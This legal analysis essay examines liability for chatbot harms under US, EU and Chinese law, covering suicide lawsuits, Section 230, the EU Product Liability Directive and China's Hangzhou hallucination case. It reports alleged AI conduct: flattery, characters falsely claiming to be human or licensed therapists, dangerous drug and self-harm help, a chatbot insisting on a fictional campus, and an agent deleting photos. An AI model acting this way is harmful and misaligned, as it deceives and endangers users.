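The complaint about flattery looks like the plaintiffs' strongest. Testing for flattery is cheap, few users would miss anything, and OpenAI promised such a test after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The complaint about constant availability is the weakest, because that availability is also one of a chatbot's main benefits to people in distress.

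The details of an alternative design can decide whether it is reasonable. In the earlier screening example, the middle threshold flagged 1,350 people who were planning suicide and 9,985 who weren't. Withholding information about methods from all of them would inconvenience some novelists and nurses. Locking all 11,335 out for a day would cut off the 1,350 at the worst moment. A jury could accept the first design as a safer alternative and reject the second.

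### Whether a warning would have helped

A failure-to-warn claim depends on someone who would have acted on a proper warning. In Garcia, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son from using the app if she had known of its dangers. The defendants objected that she hadn't claimed to monitor his technology or read warnings in general. Judge Conway knew of no authority that required a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, so the claim went ahead.

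Proving it would have been harder. Conway explained that under Florida law the claim fails if the person didn't read the warning the product already carried, or already knew of the danger. A parent who ignored every notice will have trouble persuading a jury that one more would have changed her behaviour. She may overcome that difficulty if the notices covered a different danger, for instance if they warned only of wrong answers and her child became dependent on the chatbot.

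Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* describes a lawsuit in which the parents allege that ChatGPT recommended a sedative to their son for nausea caused by another drug, without telling him that the combination could kill him. He later died after taking both with alcohol. If the allegation is accurate, the warning he needed was specific to that answer and is easy to identify, though OpenAI can still dispute whether he would have heeded it.

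### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

American courts long tended to treat suicide as the person's own act, which broke the legal link between somebody else's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions for hospitals and jails that had custody of the person, and in many states for carelessness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had physical custody of her son. Conway accepted a different basis for a duty, that the company had released an app that created a foreseeable risk it was in a position to control. A duty makes a claim possible, but the family still has to show that breaking it caused the death.

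The timing of a conversation proves little. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If the hypothetical chatbot's users resembled the general population, then

1,000,000 × 14/100,000 = 140

of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of the 140 would probably have used it in their last week. Some might have talked to it about their despair because they were already suicidal.

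The conversations are better evidence. A jury can see from them whether the chatbot supplied information the person lacked, discouraged him from telling his mother, or kept referring him to a crisis line. In Raine, OpenAI points to the referrals, but even a hundred of them would help its case less if the chatbot was giving dangerous help in between, as the parents allege. The chatbot doesn't have to be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves, but they make it harder to show that he would have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently.

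A family might lose even with good statistics. Suppose that 100 people die after similar conversations, and research shows that a safer design would have saved 30 of them, but not which 30. Civil plaintiffs generally have to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Each family can show only a 30% chance that the design caused the death, so all 100 would lose on the statistics alone, even though the developer's choice led to 30 of the deaths. A family needs evidence specific to its own case, such as an exchange in which the person hesitated and the chatbot urged him on.

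The causal chain is longer still when a user harms somebody else. In the Soelberg case, the federal judge observed that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter attacked a school in February 2026, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities.

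American law usually imposes no duty to warn strangers about another person's plans. California has made an exception for therapists since 1976, when its Supreme Court decided Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. OpenAI says it had no duty to warn in the Florida State University case, according to Law360. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger argument that OpenAI knew of the danger if they can prove the flag, but they would still need a court to extend the duty from therapists to a company that reads messages by machine.

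Courts can act sooner when the danger is still present. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept the former partner's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. The measure was interim, and the judge did not find OpenAI liable.

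### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", as Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* quotes it. If a stranger recommends a dangerous dose on a forum, a reader who takes it and is harmed generally can't sue the forum.

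The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply because OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT produces. The statute's wording supports him, since it counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it, and a chatbot generates its own answers. A developer could reply that its model only recombines other people's writing in response to the user's question. That argument seems weak in the case of the father's wrong dose, because no leaflet contained the mistake.

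The Section 230 defence is stronger when a chatbot searches the web. If it quotes a hospital's page exactly, with a link, and the hospital made the error, the information came from somebody else, but if it summarises the page and swaps the two strengths, the chatbot introduced the error. Many answers mix quotation and summary, so a court may have to go through them sentence by sentence. The Garcia ruling offers little guidance on Section 230 because the defendants relied mainly on free speech and argued that the app wasn't a product.

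### The First Amendment

The free-speech defence is more serious. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently thrown out negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Those suits concerned songs, films and games. The company also relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot produces, an argument that doesn't require the chatbot to have rights.

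Judge Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights. But she found that the defendants had compared the output with video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that leaves a decision to a language model has itself made an expressive choice. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She left the question open and could have returned to it later if the case hadn't settled.

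FIRE calls her analysis cursory. Its concern is reasonable, because if chatbot output had no protection, a state could punish a developer whose model criticised the governor. But full protection for every output would also have odd results. The maker of a calculator that gave nurses the wrong dose would not escape liability merely because the answer was displayed in words. Courts can avoid both results by looking at what the plaintiff is challenging. An order to add an age check or stop rewarding flattery restricts far less expression than damages for discussing Seneca with a teenager, although a lawyer could object that flattery is a style of expression.

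### What a disclaimer does in court

The clearest American ruling on a chatbot's disclaimers is Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. He soon learned that the accusation was false and never published it.

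In May 2025 a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment for three independent reasons. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and given the warnings, a reader in the journalist's position would not have. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that it was careless to release a program known to make mistakes, but the judge thought this standard would make every chatbot unlawful, however careful its developer. Finally, Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

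The plaintiff in Walters had unusually weak facts because the only reader disbelieved the accusation. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 and alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI search summary falsely stated that the state was suing the company. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year, alleging that its AI kept repeating falsehoods about him after he complained, and Meta settled. A disclaimer is a weaker defence when there is evidence that readers believed the statement, and a developer will find it harder to deny fault once it has received a complaint.

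The ruling also has limited value outside defamation, because a defamation claim depends on what a reader could reasonably believe, while a design claim depends on whether the company could have made the product safer. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* states that a disclaimer does not bar a product liability claim for physical injury from a new product, and that a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

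| Claim | Likely effect of "This chatbot can make mistakes" |
|---|---|
| Defamation | Can defeat the claim, especially if the reader saw the notice and doubted the answer |
| Failure to warn | Helps only if it covers the danger that injured the user |
| Defective design | Does not excuse the design; may reduce damages if the user ignored the notice |
| Deceptive advertising | Helps little if the advertising promised reliability |

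A chatbot's own statements can also undermine its disclaimer. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted, when asked, that they were real people, and that others claimed to be licensed therapists. Conway let her deceptive practices claim proceed because the complaint alleged that her son had believed the characters were real.

### Terms of use and the defence of misuse

Besides warning users, terms of use may cap what the company pays, forbid certain uses and send disputes to private arbitration instead of a court. Of these terms, arbitration can matter most. Jeffery Battle, an American veteran, sued Microsoft because the AI in its Bing search engine had confused him with a convicted man who had a similar name. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the case to arbitration under Microsoft's terms, so there was no public ruling on the AI's mistake.

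Such terms don't bind everyone who might sue. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and Garcia cancelled any that her son had made. Someone whom a user attacks never accepted the terms. Courts also seldom let a company use its terms to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer, although they may enforce a cap on liability for purely financial losses, such as a penalty that results from bad tax advice.

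OpenAI argues in Raine that Adam misused ChatGPT, because its terms forbid using it for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so unusual that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. That is hard for OpenAI to argue, because it banned use for self-harm and trained its models to respond to suicidal users.

Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what a plaintiff receives. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and found an adult user 30% at fault, he would receive $7 million. A jury would judge a sixteen-year-old by what is reasonable for his age, and he may not have understood that a sympathetic chatbot was dangerous. Since January 2026, California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

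### The attorneys general's suits

State attorneys general have a different theory, which avoids many of these obstacles. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight suits are separate but coordinated, and share long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe, when they were in fact harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that it falsely called ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

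A state that sues over deception is challenging what the company told the public. Consumer law covers both products and services, so the state doesn't have to establish which one ChatGPT is. Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. The state uses the injuries as evidence that the claims were untrue, and it generally doesn't have to prove that a false claim caused a particular death.

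The states still have to show that particular statements were likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. A parent might well rely on the age rating of 12+ or 13+ that OpenAI gave its app. The complaints also cite a weaker example, OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Few parents choose a homework assistant because of such a pledge, and OpenAI may have meant to keep it at the time.

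OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wants policies that apply to the whole industry instead of one company. The protections could help OpenAI in court, since a company that provides the protections it advertises has not deceived anyone about their existence. But their existence would not rebut evidence that OpenAI knew they often failed and advertised them without saying so.

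The possible penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a state can collect $10,000 for each violation, and 100,000 of its residents read one misleading page. The penalty is $10,000 if the page counts as one violation, but $1 billion if each reader counts as one. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to settle. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

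Penalties normally go to the state, so a family that wants compensation usually has to file its own lawsuit under general injury law or a statute such as California's SB 243. The states' cases may still help the family. If Iowa obtains internal documents showing that OpenAI doubted its own safety claims, and a court makes them public, the lawyers in San Francisco can use them too.

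## Liability in the European Union and China

An injured American user first has to persuade a judge that product law covers a chatbot. The European Union has largely removed that obstacle with a law that takes effect on 9 December 2026 and treats all software as a product. But it is still unclear whether the law covers the most common complaint about chatbots, that an answer was wrong. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court has held that a generative AI service is not a product, so a user must prove that the developer was at fault.

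### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. Both make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Lawyers disputed whether the old definition of a product covered software, which it did not mention, but the new definition explicitly includes it. According to the preamble, software is a product whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

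A free chatbot is covered if a company offers it in the course of business. Open-source software is exempt only outside commercial activity. If a pharmacy builds its chatbot on a hobbyist's free model, the pharmacy, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive covers only products launched before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that date. A correction has since fixed this, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

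Most of today's chatbots were launched earlier, and the old law still governs them until a "substantial modification" turns them into new products. Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. The memory feature that mixed up a father and his daughter might qualify because it created a new hazard, while an update that only improves accuracy might not, even if it replaces the whole model. A court may therefore have to decide which directive applies before it can consider the injury.

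### Progress in the member states

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December. By August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Reed Smith counted twelve other states with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress: Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. At least four states have therefore passed their laws, and others may have done so since August.

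If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a company. The country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ where the directive lets states choose. Each state decides, for example, whether victims can recover money for pain and suffering. States can also depart from the development-risk defence, which concerns defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

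### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the general public may expect and any special needs of the product's intended users. They also look at the design, the instructions, any ability to keep learning after launch, and reasonably foreseeable use, which includes lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children.

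A developer will argue that nobody is entitled to expect a correct dose every time, because everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. One bad answer may indeed not make a general chatbot defective, just as a medicine isn't necessarily defective because it causes a side effect in one patient in 500. But people can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect. The preamble also states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by "listing all conceivable side effects". A banner reading "This chatbot can make mistakes" is even less informative than such a list. The father's best evidence would be that the developer knew its model confused two strengths of the medicine and could easily have made it ask which bottle he had.

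The directive also holds a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a product's unexpected behaviour if the manufacturer designed the product to be capable of such behaviour. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after launch, but not if it came from software or an update under their control. Under the new rules, OpenAI could not use that defence if an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 injured somebody.

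Developers get some protection when they repair a product, because releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the previous one was defective.

### Which harms are covered

The directive covers only some kinds of harm, as these examples show.

| Harm | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | A child receives an overdose |
| Psychological harm | If medically recognised | A user has a psychotic episode that a doctor diagnoses |
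| Unhappiness or dependence without a recognised condition | No | A teenager stops answering her only friend |
| Damage to property | Unless the property is used only for work | Wrong instructions ruin a family's boiler |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Unless the data are used for work | An AI agent deletes family photos that have no backup |
| Purely financial loss | No | A tenant misses a court deadline and pays a penalty |
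| Privacy breach or discrimination | Not by themselves | A chatbot reveals a user's address |

Under the preamble, psychological harm must be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. These conditions exclude much of the slow harm in the developer's risk register. National laws may be more generous in places. The Dutch draft, for example, does not expressly require medical recognition (Covington, 2025, updated August 2026).

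Januschewsky points out that the directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage. Its exclusion of financial loss may matter more as people let AI agents handle their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details. The directive wouldn't help those customers recover the money from the agent's developer, though other laws might.

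### Getting evidence from the developer

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is hard for the father, who has his conversation with the chatbot but not the developer's test results, logs or risk register.

Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to compile its records into a new document that a layperson can understand. The father might then receive a table comparing how often the model was wrong when the question stated the strength and when it did not, instead of 3,000 marked answers.

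National drafts also differ on court-ordered disclosure. Covington reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a party to compile new documents, while Finland's lets them dictate only how a party presents existing evidence and excludes fines for refusing. Reed Smith warns that in many member states a company's correspondence with its in-house lawyers is not privileged, so a court might order the company to disclose it.

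The directive also tells courts to presume certain facts unless the developer disproves them.

| What has happened or the claimant has shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
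| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

In AI cases, the most important presumption will probably be the one for claims that are excessively difficult to prove. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of difficulty, and a claimant doesn't have to explain the system's inner workings to show this difficulty. But the directive doesn't define "likely". The preamble contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require, so it may mean no more than "more likely than not". Even by that standard, a family that could show only a 30% chance that a safer design would have prevented a death, as in the American example, would lose in Europe too.

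According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the difficulty easier to establish. The directive generally bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so a developer could challenge that wording in court.

The presumption about safety rules will probably help claimants less against an ordinary chatbot, because few mandatory safety rules apply to one. It should be more useful against high-risk AI systems, such as medical software, once the rules for those systems take effect.

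### The developer and the pharmacy

A pharmacy that offers a chatbot under its own name is a manufacturer under the directive. The developer of the underlying model is liable too, as the manufacturer of a component, if the model made the chatbot defective. If the developer is based outside the EU, the father can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

Each company is liable for the full amount. Suppose a court awards the child €60,000, and national law makes the developer responsible for 70% and the pharmacy for 30%. The father can collect all €60,000 from the pharmacy, which then has to recover €42,000 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the pharmacy bears the loss and the child is still paid.

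Contracts can't reduce what either company owes the child, but a clause requiring a pharmacist to review every dose may affect how the companies divide the bill. A special rule lets customers of small software firms agree in advance not to recover the money from those firms, though Covington notes that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out.

The developer is not liable if the defect came from the pharmacy's design or instructions. This defence could apply if the pharmacy had loaded an outdated leaflet into the chatbot. It is less certain if the developer had documented that the model confuses medicine strengths and the pharmacy launched anyway. The developer would blame the pharmacy for letting the model state doses, but the error still came from the model.

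In Januschewsky's view, a company that only uses a chatbot internally does not become a manufacturer. A tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT, for example, is still responsible for mistakes in her letters under the existing rules, but not as a manufacturer.

### The horseradish case

On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain. She sued the publisher, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

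In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that inaccurate advice in a printed newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The court reasoned that the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium, so the mistake was unrelated to the characteristics of the printed paper. The reader could still bring a claim on other grounds, such as fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary on the case, accepts the result but not all of the court's arguments.

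The court decided Krone under the 1985 directive, but the new directive makes a similar distinction. Its preamble states that information is not a product and that product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

### Is a wrong answer information or a defect?

The father's case closely resembles Krone. In both, a company gave a wrong number for using horseradish or fever syrup, and someone was hurt as a result. On this reading, the chatbot is the medium and the answer is information, which causes injury only because a person reads it and acts on it. It would also be odd for a company to be strictly liable for a wrong dose from its chatbot but not for the same dose in its newspaper. The rule on software would still have a purpose if answers were excluded, since software in a car or an insulin pump can injure people without telling them anything.

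The other reading is that the wrong answer reveals a defect in the software. The chatbot's mistake came from the model itself, whereas the mistake in Krone had nothing to do with the newspaper's paper or ink. The preamble says that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot writes its answer by executing software, while an e-book contains text that somebody wrote beforehand. The preamble also treats the live traffic data in a navigation system as a component of the product, although traffic data are information. The directive holds manufacturers responsible for unexpected behaviour, and a chatbot's behaviour consists mostly of words.

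The second reading seems better when the model gets a dose wrong by confusing two strengths, but it is weaker when the chatbot accurately quotes a website's mistake. Faults such as a memory feature mixing up two people or an agent deleting photographs should count as software defects on either reading. As in the United States, claimants therefore have a reason to challenge a chatbot's design rather than a particular sentence it produced. Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) similarly examines the design of conversational AI through product liability.

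A definite answer will take years. In Krone, the EU court replied almost seventeen months after the Austrian court asked its question and nearly four and a half years after the article was published. If the court treats chatbot answers as information, the father will have to prove fault under national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make such claims easier.

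### The campus that did not exist

The plaintiff in China's first case about harm from an AI hallucination was a man surnamed Liang, the brother of a student taking the university entrance exam, according to Huanqiu's *“如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”* (2026). On 29 June 2025 he asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a particular university, and it described a campus that did not exist.

Liang called the chatbot a liar, but it insisted that the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. When he showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted its mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026). Liang sued, but for only 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation.

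The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect. But some later accounts, including one by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, date the ruling to January 2026.

The promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law, an AI is not a legal person, so it can't make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer and had never indicated that it would be bound by the chatbot's output. The court also thought that social expectations and business customs did not yet make it reasonable to rely on such a promise. Under this reasoning, a court could reach a different result if a shop deliberately programmed its chatbot to offer refunds.

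### Why the court called it a service

Liang's claim for being misled depended on whether strict product liability applied, and the court held that it did not. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 2023, describe generative AI as a service, and the court applied the Civil Code's ordinary rule that a person is liable for harm only if at fault.

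The court gave four reasons. A general chatbot has no specific purpose and no quality standard that an inspector could apply. Its content is not usually highly dangerous. The provider can't sufficiently foresee or control what it generates. Strict liability might also overburden providers and hold back the industry. Xiao Wan, who heads one of the court's divisions, added that every answer is unique, while a traditional product has fixed functions and risks.

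These reasons are more convincing for a question about a university than for one about medicine, because a wrong dose can kill and pharmacists can check a chatbot's doses against an agreed standard. The argument about control also seems overstated, since developers' choices greatly affect how often their models guess. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who praised the judgment, acknowledged that scholars disagree strongly about which liability rule should apply.

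### The provider's three duties

The court used three duties to decide whether the company was at fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes them in detail.

A provider must strictly control toxic, harmful and illegal content. Cheng explains that this duty concerns the result, so a provider that generates prohibited content is at fault even if it tried not to.

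The provider must also tell users prominently that its answers are AI-generated and may be inaccurate. When a question involves somebody's safety or property, it must give a conspicuous warning at the right time and place. The company in Liang's case had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and the court considered these sufficient.

Finally, a provider must use its industry's standard technical measures to make answers more accurate. The Interim Measures require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but they do not require every answer to be right. The company had used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant documents before the model answers, and its model had completed the required security assessment and filing.

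The court holds services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship to higher technical standards and requires them to take special steps to protect users. China has since issued its first rules specifically for human-like companion services. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules still define the services and the regulated companies poorly, and should take users' mental state into account when identifying vulnerable people.

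Liang would probably have lost even if the company had been careless. He offered no evidence that he had missed an application or incurred extra costs, and the court found that the false campus had not materially affected his decisions. The judgment therefore offers limited guidance on physical injuries caused by chatbots, a question the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers also leave open. The full text of the judgment had not been published when they wrote in February 2026.

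Companies can also lose under the fault rule. Hogan Lovells reports that the same court held an AI platform liable because it had failed to stop users from creating and sharing models that copied Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A higher court upheld that copyright ruling.

### One wrong dose under both systems

Suppose the chatbot's developer has added a filter to block answers about children's doses, but the filter misses the father's misspelt question. The chatbot confuses the two strengths of the medicine and states too high a dose. The father gives that dose, and his child spends two nights in hospital. A banner below the chat window says that answers might be wrong.

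| What matters in court | European Union | China, if courts follow Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Software is a product, but an answer may be information | A service |
| Developer's fault | The father need not prove it if the directive applies | The father must prove it |
| Defect | He must prove it, unless the court presumes it | Not a separate requirement |
| Injury | Medical records should prove it | Medical records should prove it |
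| Causal link | The court may presume it | He must prove it |
| The banner | Cannot make a defective product safe | Helps show that the developer took care |

In Europe, the father would show the court the conversation, the bottle and the hospital's records. If the court treats the wrong answer as a software defect, he can ask for the developer's test results, which show that it knew about the confusion. An overdose is the kind of harm such a defect typically causes, so the court should presume that the defect caused it. Having tried to build a good screen would not excuse the developer.

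The developer might also blame the father for not reading the label. Under the directive, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person, or somebody for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. The injured child is not responsible for the father, so the father's mistake should not reduce the child's compensation. National law may let the developer recover part of the money from the father.

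In China, the child's claim would be stronger than Liang's because the law treats harm to a child's health as more serious than a purely economic loss. In Liang's case, the court said that such a loss was not enough to make the company's conduct unlawful, so it had to look for a breach of duty. The child's father would still have to prove fault. The developer would point to its banner, its tests and its screen, which may be better than its competitors'. The father would reply that a question about medicine called for a specific warning, and that the developer already knew about the confusion.

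The outcome would depend largely on whether the court applied its higher standard for healthcare. The developer would argue that its product is a general chatbot, like the one in Liang's case. The father could answer that a quarter of the chatbot's users ask about health, and that the developer had studied this risk. If the court nevertheless found the screen reasonable, the developer would win in China but could still lose in Europe.

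The developer's records could therefore help it in China and hurt it in Europe. In China, they may show that it took reasonable care, so Ivy Liang advises providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings. In Europe, test results from the same records may help the father prove that the chatbot was defective. Destroying them would be unwise, because a European court can presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence it should have disclosed.

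## Who should pay for harms that could not be foreseen

The developer in the fever-medicine case is easy to blame because it knew about the fault. Suppose instead that it gives its chatbot a new voice whose rhythm triggers seizures in people with a form of epilepsy that no doctor has yet described. A woman listening to the chatbot on the stairs has a seizure, falls and breaks her hip. She did nothing wrong, and on these assumptions neither did the developer. Somebody still has to pay for her operation and the months she can't work, and present law mostly leaves that cost with her.

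### Known and knowable risks

American courts developed their rule largely in asbestos cases. In Beshada v. Johns-Manville (1982), people harmed by asbestos sued manufacturers that had sold it without a warning. The manufacturers answered that nobody had known of the danger at the time. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that this, even if true, was no defence to a strict liability claim. The court reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices and that liability would give them a reason to invest in safety research. It also doubted that juries could reliably decide what scientists might have discovered decades earlier.

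California's Supreme Court took the opposite view in Anderson v. Owens-Corning (1991), another asbestos case. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known or knowable, given the best scientific and medical knowledge available when it sold the product. The court thought liability for unknowable risks would make manufacturers the insurers of everyone who used their products. The rule is still stricter than negligence, because a company that could have known of a risk can't escape liability by showing that a reasonable company would have thought a warning unnecessary.

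Most American states limit the duty to warn in roughly this way, and the New Jersey court that decided Beshada confined it to its circumstances two years later. Under Anderson, the woman on the stairs loses her warning claim if no scientist could have identified the risk. Her lawyer would therefore describe the risk more broadly. Doctors have long known that flashing lights, and more rarely sounds, can trigger seizures, so perhaps a developer could have known that a synthetic voice might too. She may do better with a design claim in California, where the consumer-expectations test depends on what users expect of a product rather than on what scientists knew.

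### The development-risk defence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is strict, but it contains a similar exception. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew or what its competitors usually test.

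The word "accessible" comes from a 1997 case in the EU's Court of Justice. An adviser to the court argued that it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about a discovery that a researcher in Manchuria had published only in Chinese, in a local journal. A company that sells language models could hardly use the language barrier as an excuse today, because its own products can translate Chinese.

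For a chatbot that the developer hosts, the relevant period continues after launch for as long as the developer controls the product. If a medical journal describes the new epilepsy in March and the woman falls in June, the developer can't rely on what scientists knew in January.

It is unclear how much this defence will protect AI developers. In principle, a tester could find any wrong answer by typing the right question, so on one reading almost every wrong answer is discoverable. A developer would reply that nobody can try every question, and that a defect counts as discoverable only if some feasible method would have found it. On either reading, the defence fails for the memory feature that confused a father with his daughter, because two testers sharing one account could have found the fault in an afternoon. The seizures are one of the rare cases in which the defence should succeed.

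Member states that excluded the defence under the old directive may keep their exclusions. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether. Any state may also add new exclusions for specific categories of product if they serve the public interest and are proportionate. If Finland keeps its exclusion, the woman could win in Helsinki and lose on the same facts in a country that allows the defence.

### What California's AB 316 removes

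California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI acted autonomously. Without the law, a company might have argued that its agent's actions broke the legal link between the company's carelessness and the loss, as a burglar's free decision to commit a crime can.

AB 316 doesn't create strict liability, because developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else. Lawyers may get around the law by rephrasing a defense it bars as one it allows. Suppose an AI agent, told to free up space on a computer, deletes a family's photographs. The developer can't argue that the agent decided to do this by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the deletion.

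AB 316 does not help the woman on the stairs, because nobody blames her fall on the chatbot's autonomy. Much is unsettled even for agents, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### An $800,000 precaution

Suppose a product has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. The expected loss is

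1/1,000 × $500 million = $500,000 a year

The only known precaution would remove the risk but costs $800,000 a year. Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer that skips it isn't careless, because the precaution costs more than the average loss of $500,000 it prevents. A strictly liable developer would skip it too, since paying damages is cheaper. So neither rule makes the product safer in the short run, but when the accident happens, the victims pay under negligence and the developer pays under strict liability.

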